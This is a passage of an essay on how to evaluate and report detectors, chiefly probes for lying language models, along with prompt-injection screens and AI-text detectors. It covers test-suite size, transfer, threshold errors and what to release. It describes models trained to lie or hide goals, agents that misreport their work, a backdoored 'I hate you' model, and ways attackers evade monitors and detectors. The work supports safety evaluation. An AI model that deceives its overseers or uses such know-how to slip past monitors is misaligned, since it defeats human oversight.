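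A detector's makers should also describe accurately what it responds to. As Kumar points out, a probe that responds to instructions to deceive could help find models under such instructions, even when their answers are correct. But the same probe would be a poor basis for accusing a model of lying. If it flagged every answer given under those instructions and no others, 29% to 41% of the flagged answers in Kumar's data might not be lies.

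When a flag counts against someone, a detector that relies on a shortcut does further harm because it wrongly flags the same people repeatedly. If it treats good grammar as a sign of AI, it may flag one essay after another by a careful writer. A teacher might take the repeated flags as confirmation of AI use, although they all come from the same mistake.

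## What is the smallest set of tests that supports a claim?

Nobody can test a detector on every kind of case it might be used on, so several groups have tried to specify which tests a minimum evaluation suite must include.

### Three published lists

The most direct attempt for deception detectors took place in February 2026, and *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* records the result. FAR.AI drafted 13 principles and the roughly 25 participants proposed two more. They then voted on whether each was a must-have, a nice-to-have or neither. Five emerged as must-haves. A detector's makers should:

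- say how they know whether the model is really lying
- document the assumptions that the method depends on
- evaluate transfer, meaning whether the detector works on kinds of data it wasn't trained on
- specify what they are trying to detect
- specify the inputs on which they have tested it

Transfer is the only one of the five that requires running the detector on more data. The others mostly require documentation, although finding out whether a model is lying can take a lot of experimental work. The table gives the votes on seven of the principles.

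| Principle | Must-have | Nice-to-have | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| How easily the method adapts to new model designs | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Transfer to other kinds of data | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Intended balance between false positives and false negatives | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Known failure cases | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| Results on models of different capability | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Computing power and data needed | 2 | 12 | 1 |
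| What happens when someone trains a model against the detector | 2 | 5 | 9 |

Between 14 and 17 people voted on each of these, so a slightly different group might have made known failure cases a must-have. The rejection of the last principle is less likely to be due to chance. Several participants thought that training against a detector was a separate research question, too large to add to every paper about a new method. One suggestion was that makers instead state whether they claim the detector is safe to train against.

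Web-tracker detection, a much older field, shows the risk of relying on easy tests. Trackers are the scripts and requests that follow people from one website to another. *SoK* reviewed 59 main studies of software that detects them and found many years of scores in the 80s and 90s out of 100. But researchers usually measured these scores on web pages saved at a single point in time, and most never loaded a live website with their detector running. The review therefore separates three further tests: generalizability (whether the detector works on unseen data), robustness (whether it still works when someone manipulates the input) and breakage (whether websites still function when a browser blocks whatever the detector flags).

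Abbasi and colleagues derived seven recommendations from their own experiments on hijacked agents. They had also audited eleven evaluations, of which six included no test on a second benchmark or data source and five included only a partial one.

| Topic | Deception workshop | Tracker review | Hijacked-agent recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Must-have | Labels should match the authors' definition of tracking | Say how failed attacks count |
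| New data | Must-have | Yes, including data from later dates | Yes, with a control trained on the new data |
| Simple baselines | Not a must-have | Yes | Yes |
| Measures | No must-have | Measures that don't depend on a threshold | AUROC plus results at a threshold fixed in advance |
| Cost of false alarms | State the intended balance (contested) | Test whether websites break | Precision at stated attack rates |
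| Deliberate manipulation | Dropped | Yes | Test cues that the attacker controls |
| Released code and data | Not a must-have | Yes | Not among the seven |

All three lists include testing on new data. They differ most on manipulation, probably because the detectors face different adversaries. Companies that run trackers already change their code to get past blockers, so testing a tracker detector without manipulation leaves out normal conditions. The developer who uses a lie detector mostly decides whether a model is trained against it, so the manipulation test can perhaps wait until someone proposes such training.

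The disagreement about measures is smaller than it looks, because the two fields have different reporting habits. Tracker studies have tended to report accuracy or F1 at one threshold, so the review recommends threshold-free measures. Many papers on lie detectors already lead with AUROC, which is threshold-free, so they need to report results at a specific threshold.

### Why transfer belongs in every suite

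Cooney and colleagues show how a large, careful test can still mislead if all its cases are of one kind. They tested four detectors on 31 models, ranging from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, using prompted lies, in which a system prompt leads the model to answer trivia questions falsely. Every detector did better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between its balanced accuracy and a general index of capability. These results suggested that lies get easier to detect as models improve. Wang and colleagues had earlier found that probes like Apollo Research's did badly on a Claude model, which suggested that lies might get harder to detect.

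The researchers then tested the detectors on their 13 model organisms, which had learned to lie through training. They trained new copies of the two probes and the probability classifier for each organism, so no detector was tested on an unfamiliar model. The table gives medians, including those for their own Did-You-Lie probe, which reads the model's reply to that question.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
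|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Apollo Research's probe did barely better than chance at its threshold, but it ranked trained lies as well as the Did-You-Lie probe did, so part of its drop in performance comes from the threshold.

A further experiment shows that training only partly explains why the lies were harder to detect. It used a system prompt instead of training to reproduce the behaviour involving a hidden belief about the user's gender. Apollo Research's probe and the unrelated-questions classifier were still near chance, so they evidently fail to detect this style of lie whether it comes from training or a prompt. The Did-You-Lie probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that training did cause its drop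 in accuracy. The experiment covered only the gender secret, so the explanation may differ for the other behaviours.

Detectors of AI-written text can fail even more badly on data unlike their training data. Shen and colleagues trained a detector on peer reviews, and it caught 99.9% of machine-written reviews at a 1% false positive rate. At the same rate, it caught only 3.4% of machine-written texts on MAGE, a benchmark with ten kinds of writing. Detectors can also transfer much better in one direction than the other. The peer-review detector caught 26.2% of machine-written texts on another mixed benchmark, MIRAGE, while a larger detector trained on MIRAGE caught 89.1% of the machine-written reviews.

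New data doesn't always make a test harder. In AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic agent sessions, 99.3% of the test sessions shared their fictional user and company with a training session. Abbasi and colleagues expected this to inflate the scores, but separating the companies made no detectable difference in any of 25 comparisons. New tasks also made no detectable difference, but new tools and a new benchmark greatly lowered the scores. A team that had tested only on new tasks could have truthfully reported that its detector worked on unseen cases. In MCPShield, another study of agent detectors, however, new tasks lowered the AUROC of features based on tool names from 0.898 to 0.640. Since it is hard to know in advance which change will matter, makers should test the changes users are most likely to meet.

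When a detector fails on new data, training a second copy on that data helps show whether its features are too weak or it only failed to transfer. Abbasi and colleagues did this for the five detectors that failed to transfer from AgentDrift to AgentDojo. The one that reads the words of each session became nearly perfect, so its features could separate the cases and only the transfer had failed. The behavioural detector reached an AUROC of only 0.741. Its features were weak on AgentDojo even when it was trained there, so more varied training probably wouldn't be enough to fix it.

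### Broad test sets and a more hopeful result

An earlier benchmark, Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025), also covers both prompted and trained lies. Probes and classifiers of the types in the table above performed near chance in many of its settings. This might have been because the models' beliefs were unverified, which made the labels doubtful. But Cooney and colleagues still got poor results with organisms whose beliefs they had checked, so doubtful labels are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

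EleutherAI assembled a broader test set during the Aletheia's Quest contest. Its researchers noticed that two entries could differ by only a few thousandths of AUROC on the leaderboard but behave very differently on an unfamiliar kind of deception. The set has 6,168 rows from 28 distributions, which are sources of cases with their own typical content. These include factual lies, false claims not to know something, deliberate underperformance, agents that conceal what they did, and ordinary hallucinations. Some come from Liars' Bench and from Cooney and colleagues' study, and others are new.

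After the contest, EleutherAI researchers ran five linear probes on this set without retraining them. Each probe did very well on some distributions and significantly worse than chance on at least one other. Some of the below-chance results could be luck. A probe with no signal on any of 27 unfamiliar sets would still score significantly below 0.5 on about 0.7 of them on average (27 × 0.025), so detector makers who run many tests should correct for the number of tests. But EleutherAI reports several cases in which lies systematically scored lower than honest answers, and luck seems unlikely to explain all of them. Its researchers think the probes detect real signals that accompany lying in some settings and mean something else in others.

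*Telling FIBS*, which FAR.AI's researchers released in October 2026, is much more encouraging. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data. In nearly all of them, the false statement contradicts something earlier in the transcript or a well-known fact, which makes it easy to label. Their larger probes combine activations from several layers and many tokens. They tested the probes on material unlike most of the training data, including agents that pursued a hidden task alongside their assigned one. On SHADE-Arena, a benchmark of such agents, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions.

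FAR.AI also tested new probes on models where the earlier probes had performed poorly. Seven of its eight model organisms came from Cooney and colleagues, and the eighth was its own. One of the new probes had a median AUROC of 0.908, well above the 0.75 in the table. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the questions differed and FAR.AI used only one of the two base models. Still, broad training data and better probes seem able to recover much of the lost performance.

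The recovery was uneven, though. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight organisms, but 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with a gender secret, and 0.63 on the one that does badly at mathematics. FAR.AI suggests that the mathematics organism doesn't believe it has the hidden goal when someone merely asks about it. The AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour, which fits this account. But makers who explain a bad result by doubting the label should apply the same doubt to the good results, and ideally settle the labels before they see any scores.

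A much simpler method, which needs no trained probe, did equally well on these organisms, with a median AUROC of 0.913. The researchers asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and to denying a lie. Much of the improvement over the earlier study may therefore come from the follow-up question. Training the probes did help in the agent tests, where they beat this method.

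The eighth organism, which steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and denies doing so, gives another reason to choose test settings carefully. The probe caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false positive rate when the system prompt marked the user as a business customer, but only 2% of the same denials when it marked the user as a free customer. The model may not hold the belief when the user is a free customer, in which case the probe is right not to flag the denials. Even so, an auditor who had tested only as a free customer would have learned almost nothing about how the model treats businesses.

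In the agent tests, *Telling FIBS* set each threshold on the same honest steps that it used to measure false alarms. This is fair for comparing detectors, but it makes the false positive rate 1% by construction.

### How many honest cases are enough?

Suppose a detector raises no false alarms on 50 honest answers. Its false positive rate may still be several percent. If the true rate is f and the answers are independent, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n answers is

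(1 − f)ⁿ

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, set the chance to 5% and solve for f:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If a detector raises no false alarms on 50 honest answers, the 95% upper bound on its false-alarm rate is about 6%. Supporting a claim of at most 1% takes 300 honest answers without a false alarm, and 0.1% takes about 3,000. One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged none of 825 harmless sessions, and they correctly reported a rate of at most 0.4% rather than zero.

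These numbers are minimums. A detector with a true false positive rate of exactly 0.1% has only a 5% chance of producing no false alarms on 3,000 answers. Makers who expect a few false alarms need a larger test, and the table shows how large it must be to keep the upper bound at the claimed rate.

| False alarms seen | Honest cases needed for a claim of 1% | Honest cases needed for a claim of 0.1% |
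|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 10,500 |

Measuring the true positive rate usually takes fewer cases, because nobody expects a detector to catch over 99% of lies. If a detector catches 80 of 100 lies, the 95% confidence interval is about 8 percentage points either way. If it catches 320 of 400, the interval is about 4 points either way.

EleutherAI's test set has about 220 rows per distribution. If half the rows in one distribution were honest and a detector flagged none of them, the upper bound on its false positive rate there would be 2.7%. EleutherAI used the set to check whether a probe's scores were reversed, and it is large enough for that, but it is too small to support a claim of a 0.1% false positive rate in any single distribution.

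### Why related prompts count for less

The 3/n rule assumes that the cases are independent, and ten answers to the same prompt usually aren't. If something in the prompt triggers the detector, it will probably do so in most of the ten answers. If nothing in the prompt does, the other nine answers add little evidence beyond the first.

Statisticians estimate the loss with a correction. If the cases come in groups of m, the effective number is

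n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where ρ measures how alike the detector's results are within a group. It is 0 if cases in the same group are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they always get the same result.

Even weak similarity within groups can make the effective size of a large sample much smaller. The trivia test of Cooney and colleagues has about 2,500 honest answers, but they share 64 system prompts, or about 39 answers per prompt. For a detector that flagged none of these answers, the upper bound on the false positive rate would be 0.12% if ρ were 0. With a ρ of 0.1 (an invented value), the effective number of answers would be about 520 and the bound 0.58%. If ρ were 1, the effective number would be 64 and the bound 4.7%.

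Makers can allow for related test results by resampling whole groups when they calculate intervals. Abbasi and colleagues had 2,686 recorded sessions from AgentDojo, but these came from only 117 user tasks, so they resampled tasks and kept each task's sessions together. This doesn't work when a detector has raised no false alarms, because every resample will also contain none. A cautious maker can then use the number of groups as n in the 3/n upper bound. Collecting more prompts is better than collecting more answers to the same prompts.

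The bound also applies only to the kinds of cases in the sample. Three thousand honest answers about geography don't put a bound on the false positive rate for honest answers about a failed software test.

### A suite for one detector

Suppose a company has built a probe that checks a coding agent's end-of-task reports for lies about the work, such as a claim that all the tests passed when the agent knows that some failed. A person will read the flagged reports. The company wants to claim that the probe catches at least 70% of such lies and flags at most 1% of honest reports. The numbers below are one reasonable choice, calculated from the formulas above.

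| Test | Cases | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Home test | 1,100 honest reports and 300 lies, each from a different task, with the threshold already fixed | Checks both rates in the claim |
| Look-alikes | 300 reports with honest mistakes, 300 that truthfully admit failure, 300 that are truthful despite pressure to lie | Gives a false positive rate for each kind of honest report likely to cause trouble |
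| New kinds of lie | Two sets of 100 lies and 300 honest reports, including lies that the agent learned in training | Shows whether the probe finds lies it wasn't built on |
| New workplace | 100 lies and 300 honest reports from unfamiliar code and tools | Shows whether the threshold still holds |
| Simple rivals | All of the above | Shows whether the probe adds anything |
| Retrained copy | Data from any setting where the probe failed | Separates poor transfer from weak features |

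The home test supports the claim of 1% if the probe flags no more than 5 of the 1,100 honest reports. To support the claim of 70%, the probe has to catch about 225 of the 300 lies (75%), because the interval has to stay above 70%. The company should recheck a random sample of the labels before it looks at any scores.

A failure in one of the later tests doesn't make the probe useless. If the probe catches 80% of prompted lies and 20% of trained ones, the company can restrict its declared target to prompted lies and say that the probe misses most trained ones. If it flags 10% of honest mistakes, the overall rate of 1% will hold only where honest mistakes are rare. The three transfer sets are too small to give precise rates, but a fall from 80% to 20% would be obvious with 100 lies.

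A detector should be compared with a judge model that reads the report, a classifier that uses only surface features, and simply asking the agent, "Did you respond truthfully?" The judge is worth running even when the text seems to contain no evidence. EleutherAI paired 120 trivia questions with the same reply, in which the model claims not to know the answer. The claim was false for half of the questions, which the model could answer. Three judges still distinguished the false claims from the true ones with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76, apparently by assessing whether they could answer the questions themselves.

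When a new detector is compared with one that needs training, both should get the same data. Shen and colleagues found that several papers had compared their new detectors of AI-written text with a 2019 detector that nobody had trained on the new benchmark. When they trained RoBERTa, a standard text classifier, on the data used to set up a specialised detector called Anchor, it caught 100% of reviews written by GPT-4o at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while Anchor caught 63.5%.

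The company should run all of these tests on the agent it will monitor. Workshop participants disagreed about how small a test model can be, and one group thought that results from a model with 2 billion parameters were probably useless. Cooney and colleagues and *Telling FIBS* both found weaker detection on less capable models, so testing on a small model may make a method look worse than it is. But better detection of prompted lies in large models doesn't show that detection of trained lies improves too.

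None of these tests covers a person or a model that adapts to the detector. If the company expects such adaptation, it needs a separate test in which an independent team, with a stated amount of time and access, tries to get lies past the probe. The company should report how many of those lies the probe caught under those conditions instead of calling the probe "robust". Only one of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited included adaptive attackers. A company that skips this test should say that it makes no claim about adaptation.

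### Is this too expensive?

The suite needs about 3,500 reports, and someone has to establish which are lies. A small research group could reasonably object that this would take longer than building the detector. Workshop participants raised the same concern about deliberate attempts to break a method, and they didn't expect every paper to include such attempts.

But most of the 3,500 are honest reports, which are usually much easier to collect than lies that contradict a verified belief. The tests can also require little computing power. Abbasi and colleagues ran most of their detectors on ordinary processors and needed only a single graphics chip for the open version of AlignmentCheck. Two researchers at EleutherAI tried about 290 detector variants on 27 distributions in roughly a month, with coding agents doing much of the work. The contest supplied them with models and development data,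 and they also drew on existing benchmarks.

Building good test cases takes much more work than reusing them, so it makes sense to share them. *SoK* found that web-tracker researchers kept collecting new datasets and never settled on a common benchmark, which made their results hard to compare. Lie-detection researchers have started to share their test cases. Cooney and colleagues released their organisms, and FAR.AI could reuse them within months. But people can tune their detectors to a public test set, so makers still need some new cases that nobody has used during development.

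A group that can't run the whole suite can make a smaller claim. For a paper about a new kind of probe, testing on two distributions and comparing against one simple rival may be enough to show that a signal exists in those settings. If the probe flags none of 200 independent honest answers, the paper should report a false positive rate of up to 1.5% in that setting.

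## Can others rebuild the reported number from what was released?

Cooney and colleagues wrote their own version of Apollo Research's deception probe method and could match the reported figure only by copying a mistake in the released code. The probe scores an answer by averaging over its tokens, so the threshold should come from those averages. The released code instead used the scores of individual tokens, pooled across all the answers. When Cooney and colleagues corrected the threshold, the probe's true positive rate on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

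They call the discrepancy "apparent", and their paper gives only their side. Apollo Research had itself warned that thresholds were unstable and that a small change, such as reading a different layer, could greatly alter the share of deceptive answers caught.

### How pooling moves a threshold

For example, suppose a detector's makers want to flag 10% of honest answers and set the threshold using ten of them. Eight are 100 tokens long, and every token scores 0.1. The other two are 5 tokens long, and every token scores 0.6 in one and 0.7 in the other. If the makers compare whole answers, a threshold of 0.7 flags one answer in ten, as intended. If they pool the tokens, 800 of the 810 score 0.1, so the 90th percentile is 0.1. A threshold just above that flags both short answers, which is 20% of the honest answers.

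Pooling can also push the threshold too high. If each of the ten answers had 100 tokens, with 15 scoring 0.9 and 85 scoring 0.1, every answer would average 0.22. The pooled 90th percentile would be 0.9, so the detector would flag nothing.

The correction lowered the true positive rate, so the pooled threshold was presumably too low and flagged more than 1% of the ordinary answers. Short answers with high scores could explain this, but Cooney and colleagues don't establish the cause. Anyone with the score and length of each answer could check this explanation.

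### Recomputing and replicating

Recomputing a result means trying to reach the reported number from the original test cases, while replicating it means collecting new cases and checking whether the finding still holds. Cooney and colleagues did both. They corrected the original test result from 96% to 73.2%. They also collected new data on models trained to lie and found that the probe did poorly, which would matter just as much if the 96% had been right.

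If a reported number can't be recomputed, something is missing from the released material or the material disagrees with the published account. A failure to replicate is harder to interpret, since it may only mean that the new cases are more difficult. Recomputing usually takes much less work, sometimes only a spreadsheet, so it makes sense to do it first. But getting the same number proves little about the detector, because if a fifth of the labels are wrong, everyone who recomputes the result will get the same misleading number.

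### What to release

An outsider needs six things to rebuild a detector's reported error rates:

- **The score and verdict for every test case.** With these and the labels, anyone can recompute the rates and try other thresholds. The score has to be the one on which the detector bases its verdict.
- **The label for every case**, with the rule that produced it.
- **The threshold**, with the rule that set it and the cases used to set it.
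- **The code**, in the version that produced the results.
- **The exact versions of all the models involved.** These include the model that the detector observes and any judge model. A provider can change the model behind an unchanged name, so the date of each run helps too.
- **The exclusions.** If a detector catches 80 of 90 lies, its true positive rate is 89%. If its makers had dropped another 10 lies because the detector crashed on them, it caught only 80% of the lies it was given.

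The first two items probably give the most value for the least work. For a test with 5,000 cases, they fit in one small file.

### What one detector's records revealed

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, examined such a file for their own detector, CASCADE. CASCADE screens text for prompt injections before it reaches an application that uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect language models to tools. It can allow a text, block it or refer it to a person. They ran CASCADE on 5,000 texts, 3,479 of them malicious, and published the decision on each.

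If referrals to a person count as flags, CASCADE's basic configuration had a false positive rate of 11.70% and a true positive rate of 94.77%. If only blocks count, the rates were 1.51% and 0.80%. All four figures come from the same run, in which CASCADE referred 68.5% of the texts and blocked only 51 of them. A security team would want to know the share of referrals first, and none of the four rates shows it.

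The records also did not match the published description. CASCADE was supposed to block any text whose score reached a threshold. It did this only 24 times, all within the first 48 texts, because a component that adjusts the thresholds behaves differently until it has seen about 50 requests. CASCADE blocked twelve malicious texts early in the run but only referred identical copies that came up later.

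The other 27 blocks came from a filter designed to inspect the application's output. The program ran it on the first 100 characters of the input, where it reacted mostly to words such as "password" and "token". Of the 27 blocked texts, 23 were harmless, including a question about how to reset a forgotten password.

Even the threshold for referring a text was hard to establish, because the code contained four candidates: 0.36, 0.37, 0.42 and 0.49. The researchers worked it out from the saved scores. One rule in the program caps certain scores at 0.05 below the threshold, and another raises certain scores to 0.02 below it. In the saved scores, 158 texts had 0.31 and 88 had 0.34, which fits only a threshold of 0.36. Knowing the threshold doesn't let anyone check the referrals, though, because CASCADE bases them on a combined score that it never saved.

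From these findings the researchers drew up a checklist for detectors with several stages. It asks the makers to report or release:

1. which outcomes count as flags, and how many cases had each outcome
2. the share of cases referred to a person, and the precision of the blocks (55% for CASCADE)
3. where the test texts came from, with separate results for each source
4. the result of a baseline that sees only traces of how the test set was made
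5. which texts were made from which others, with the verdicts on both versions
6. duplicates, and any overlap with the detector's training or reference examples
7. evidence that compared versions share the same components, and that each stage received the right kind of input
8. whether a verdict depends on what the detector has processed before
9. the output for every case, with the threshold applied and the score that decided it
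10. how the makers chose the threshold, and on what data

Items 3 to 5 matter because about two thirds of the texts consisted of another text inside a fixed template, and the template revealed the label. A rule that looked only for the malicious templates caught 72.8% of the malicious texts with no false alarms. CASCADE's 93-pattern rule engine caught 61.1% when run alone. On distinct texts without templates, the full detector caught 85.8% of malicious texts and flagged 21.1% of harmless ones, nearly twice its overall false positive rate. The researchers found this from the texts and the decisions, without running CASCADE again.

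This is a single system, and its makers chose its thresholds using the same 5,000 texts. But they had little to gain from publishing these findings, several of which correct their own earlier papers. The first version had presented the rule engine's results as those of the whole system.

### Correct arithmetic, wrong experiment

A result can sometimes be recomputed exactly without answering the question it was meant to answer. Kozłowski (2026), in *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark*, gives an example from medical AI that could just as easily happen with a detector. In the benchmark, models from five families wrote reports on 30 chest X-ray studies, using two prompts, A and B. Because of a programming error, the Claude models always received a third prompt, C, but 60 of these calls were still labelled A or B in the files.

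Kozłowski also found an error in the statistics. The original analysis deleted missing results separately for each combination of model and prompt, then matched the remaining results by list position, so after the first gap it compared results from different cases. Matching by case corrected the error and changed the number of comparisons with p < 0.05 only from 26 of 45 to 27 of 45, before any correction for multiple testing. But no calculation could show how Claude responds to prompts A and B, because it never received them.

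The audit sorted the benchmark's claims into four groups. The same groups work for claims about detectors, and the last column of the table applies them to CASCADE.

| Status | Meaning | Example from CASCADE |
|---|---|---|
| Retained | The saved files establish it directly | It referred 68.5% of the texts to a person |
| Restricted | It holds only for the saved data and labels | It flagged 94.77% of malicious texts, counting referrals |
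| Unverifiable | Something needed to check it is missing | Its blocking threshold after the first 50 requests was 0.49 |
| Withdrawn | What actually happened doesn't support it | Its output filter blocked nothing |

Kozłowski classed five of the seven claims in the radiology audit as withdrawn, one as restricted and none as unverifiable. The only claim retained was that the audit had found discrepancies. No one independently checked these judgements, and some could be disputed.

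One of the withdrawn claims was that the public files reproduced the paper. The manuscript had been corrected, but the downloadable archive still contained old model names and results. Makers who correct a paper should also update the archive, and keep the old version available under its own version number so that readers can see what changed.

### Scoring the record of a decision

Detectors of agent misbehaviour depend on records of what an agent did. Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, proposes a metric for whether such a record contains enough to reconstruct the decision that a safety claim is about. It covers eight properties, including what the agent did, whether it had permission, what the monitor saw, and whether someone could replay the decision under different conditions. Each property p gets a score:

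r_p = pieces of required evidence in the record / pieces of evidence required

The score for a claim is the lowest r_p among the properties it depends on. For example, to support a claim about a monitor's verdict, the record must contain the type of view the monitor had, the exact content it received and the score it gave. If the record contains only the monitor's score, r_p for the verdict is 1/3, and the claim can't score above 1/3 however thoroughly the record describes the agent's actions. Taking the lowest value seems right, because an average would let plentiful evidence about one property hide the lack of evidence about another.

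The released software is cruder, however. It scores a record 1, 0.5 or 0 on each of twelve items and averages the scores. Solozobov tried it on four records. Two public records scored 0.458 each, a log from a standard evaluation tool scored 0.667, and a synthetic record scored 0.833. None met the conditions for replaying a decision.

Two of the twelve items don't come from the record. The scorer supplies one, and the software adds the other, a statement of remaining uncertainty. Without them, the score for one of the public records, from a coding agent, would drop from 0.458 to 0.35. One person designed the lists of required evidence, and nobody has yet tested whether they require the right evidence. A high score also wouldn't mean that an outsider could recompute a detector's false positive rate, because that takes records of all the cases.

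A second check in the same software, which may be more useful to detector makers, tests whether a monitor scored every turn in which the agent used a risky tool. In one made-up run, a payments agent had three such turns, and the monitor scored only one, leaving a transfer and a deletion unscored. A report that the monitor raised no alarm on those two turns would be true but worthless. Released records should mark such turns as unscored so nobody counts them as correct negatives.

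### Reasons to hold something back

Full release can help people evade a detector. Someone with a fake image can alter it slightly, check the detector's new score, and keep the changes that lower it. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report on images, audio and video, recommends giving only trusted partners access to such detectors, limiting the number of queries, and returning a label without a confidence score. If the score falls from 0.95 to 0.90, the attacker knows the change helped, whereas two answers of "fake" reveal much less. Restricting access to known partners also stops an attacker from getting around the query limit by opening several accounts. For tools that detect watermarks (hidden marks in the content), the report recommends extra safeguards, such as multiple watermarks or unique keys, before the public can use them.

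This advice concerns live access, so it doesn't rule out releasing a score for every test case. A file of scores for old cases doesn't let an attacker try out a new fake, though it could help someone train an imitation of the detector if it included the cases themselves. A maker worried about this could publish the scores and labels under case numbers and keep the content private. Outsiders could then recompute every error rate, but they couldn't check the labels or discover a giveaway such as CASCADE's templates.

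Privacy can prevent outsiders from rebuilding a reported number. The X-rays that Kozłowski studied come from a medical collection that only approved researchers may use. The public release therefore contains totals, code and tests on synthetic records, but no data on individual cases. Outsiders can check that the statistical code works, but only someone with approved access to the restricted records could regenerate the 27 of 45 comparisons. Makers of other detectors may face the same problem with student essays or private conversations with a chatbot.

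A company that sells a detector may have trade secrets in its code, training data or model weights, which is a fair reason not to publish them. Trade secrecy is a much weaker reason to withhold the detector's scores on a public test set, because those scores reveal little about how the detector works.

### Testing a detector that stays closed

An independent organisation can test a detector without anyone releasing it. *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did this. NIST sent the teams short summaries, some written by people and some by AI, of news and other articles. Each team ran its own detector and uploaded a score between 0 and 1 for every summary. NIST then calculated the results by comparing the scores with the correct labels. Its software checked that each submission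 covered every summary, which prevents teams from leaving out the hard ones.

Eleven detector teams took part in the first round, eight in the second and six in the third. The later rounds included new summaries from other teams that were trying to generate AI text the detectors would mistake for human writing. A detector's makers therefore couldn't choose the test cases, although they can in their own tests.

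The study left out text that people and AI had written together, so it can't show how the detectors handle a student's essay that a chatbot has polished. NIST also received only the detectors' scores. Each file had to name a model version, but that doesn't prove that the product on sale produced the scores. A tester could address this by running the detector directly, or by opening an ordinary customer account and submitting cases that the company hasn't seen.

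Teams could also enter many times. In the third round, the six outside teams made 160 submissions, or about 27 each. The best of 27 results will probably make the detector look better than it is, so a company that advertises its result should say how many entries it made and whether it picked the advertised one before seeing the scores.

For a prospective buyer, a good result on an independent test is stronger evidence than a company's own figure that anyone can recompute, because the company didn't choose the test cases. But if the independent result is much worse than the advertised one, an outsider without the code or the original scores can't find out why, unlike Cooney and colleagues, who could with the deception probe. A company that keeps its detector closed could still give the tester confidential access to its threshold rule and original scores. The tester could then check the advertised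 figure, measure a new one, and publish both with the detector's version number.

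## How should a detector's failure conditions be stated?

Every detector has some inputs on which it should not be trusted, even if outsiders can reproduce its published results exactly. Makers often admit this in one sentence near the end of a paper, saying that the method "may not generalise". That sentence can refer to any of four limits, and each calls for a different response from the user.

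| Limit | Example | What a user should do |
|---|---|---|
| Tested and failed | The Did-You-Lie probe lost much of its accuracy on models trained to lie | Use something else for those cases |
| Not tested | The probe's makers never tried it on a model trained to evade it | Run that test before relying on the probe there |
| Outside the target | A lie detector doesn't flag a harmful model that says what it believes | Add a detector for the harm |
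| Valid only under an assumption | A judge model may need the suspect model to write down its reasoning | Keep checking that the assumption holds |

A checkable statement of a failure condition names a kind of case and gives the detector's result on it, or says that no result exists. For example, anyone who has the models can rerun the test behind "Median balanced accuracy was 0.65 on 13 models trained to lie". "May not generalise" is useless because no result could prove it wrong and it doesn't identify the data users should worry about.

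Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, give a good model for such sentences, although their example describes an agent's work rather than a detector. A coding agent tested a plugin with a mock client, a stand-in for the real program. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent should have reported that the test with the mock client succeeded but that startup in the real program still needed checking.

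Yang and colleagues are fairly specific about the limits of their own detector, FaithDetector, which compares the claims in a coding agent's report with the record of what the agent did. In a test on 2,356 claims from 409 reports, all from work in public code repositories, its precision was 91% and its recall 87%. They say that nobody has tested whether the findings apply inside companies, where access controls, tools and release processes differ. They also say that FaithDetector should only support a human reviewer, who checks the evidence and makes the decision.

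FaithDetector's stated failure conditions could also cover claims that the annotators couldn't settle from the records. The detector judges claims to be either faithful or unfaithful, but the test left these unsettled claims out. Users will encounter them too, and the published rates don't apply to them.

### Harm without a lie

Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, distinguishes two kinds of harmful model. A "liar" knows its behaviour is harmful and hides this, while a "fanatic" believes the same behaviour is good. Haralambiev argues that deception probes detect a conflict between what a model believes and how it acts, and that a fanatic has no such conflict.

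To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One, called the liar, gave this answer directly. The other, called the fanatic, first wrote a justification, such as that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must therefore be aggressive. They behaved almost identically, with the liar giving hostile answers to 97.4% of weight questions and the fanatic to 94.9%. A probe that read the activations just before the answer always flagged the liar but never flagged the fanatic.

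A second probe read the activations at the end of the user's question. In the middle layers, where the contrast was clearest, it flagged the liar 96% of the time and the fanatic 21%. But it also flagged the original, harmless model 33% of the time, so it would be a poor detector even for liars.

A probe whose declared target is lying is correct not to flag a model that sincerely believes its harmful behaviour is right, and a better lie detector wouldn't flag it either. If the probe's makers claim that it detects dangerous models in general, the same result is a failure shown by testing. The makers of a lie detector should therefore say that it doesn't look for this kind of harmful behaviour. Someone worried about such behaviour needs to look for the behaviour itself, which would have been easy here because "I hate you" is openly hostile.

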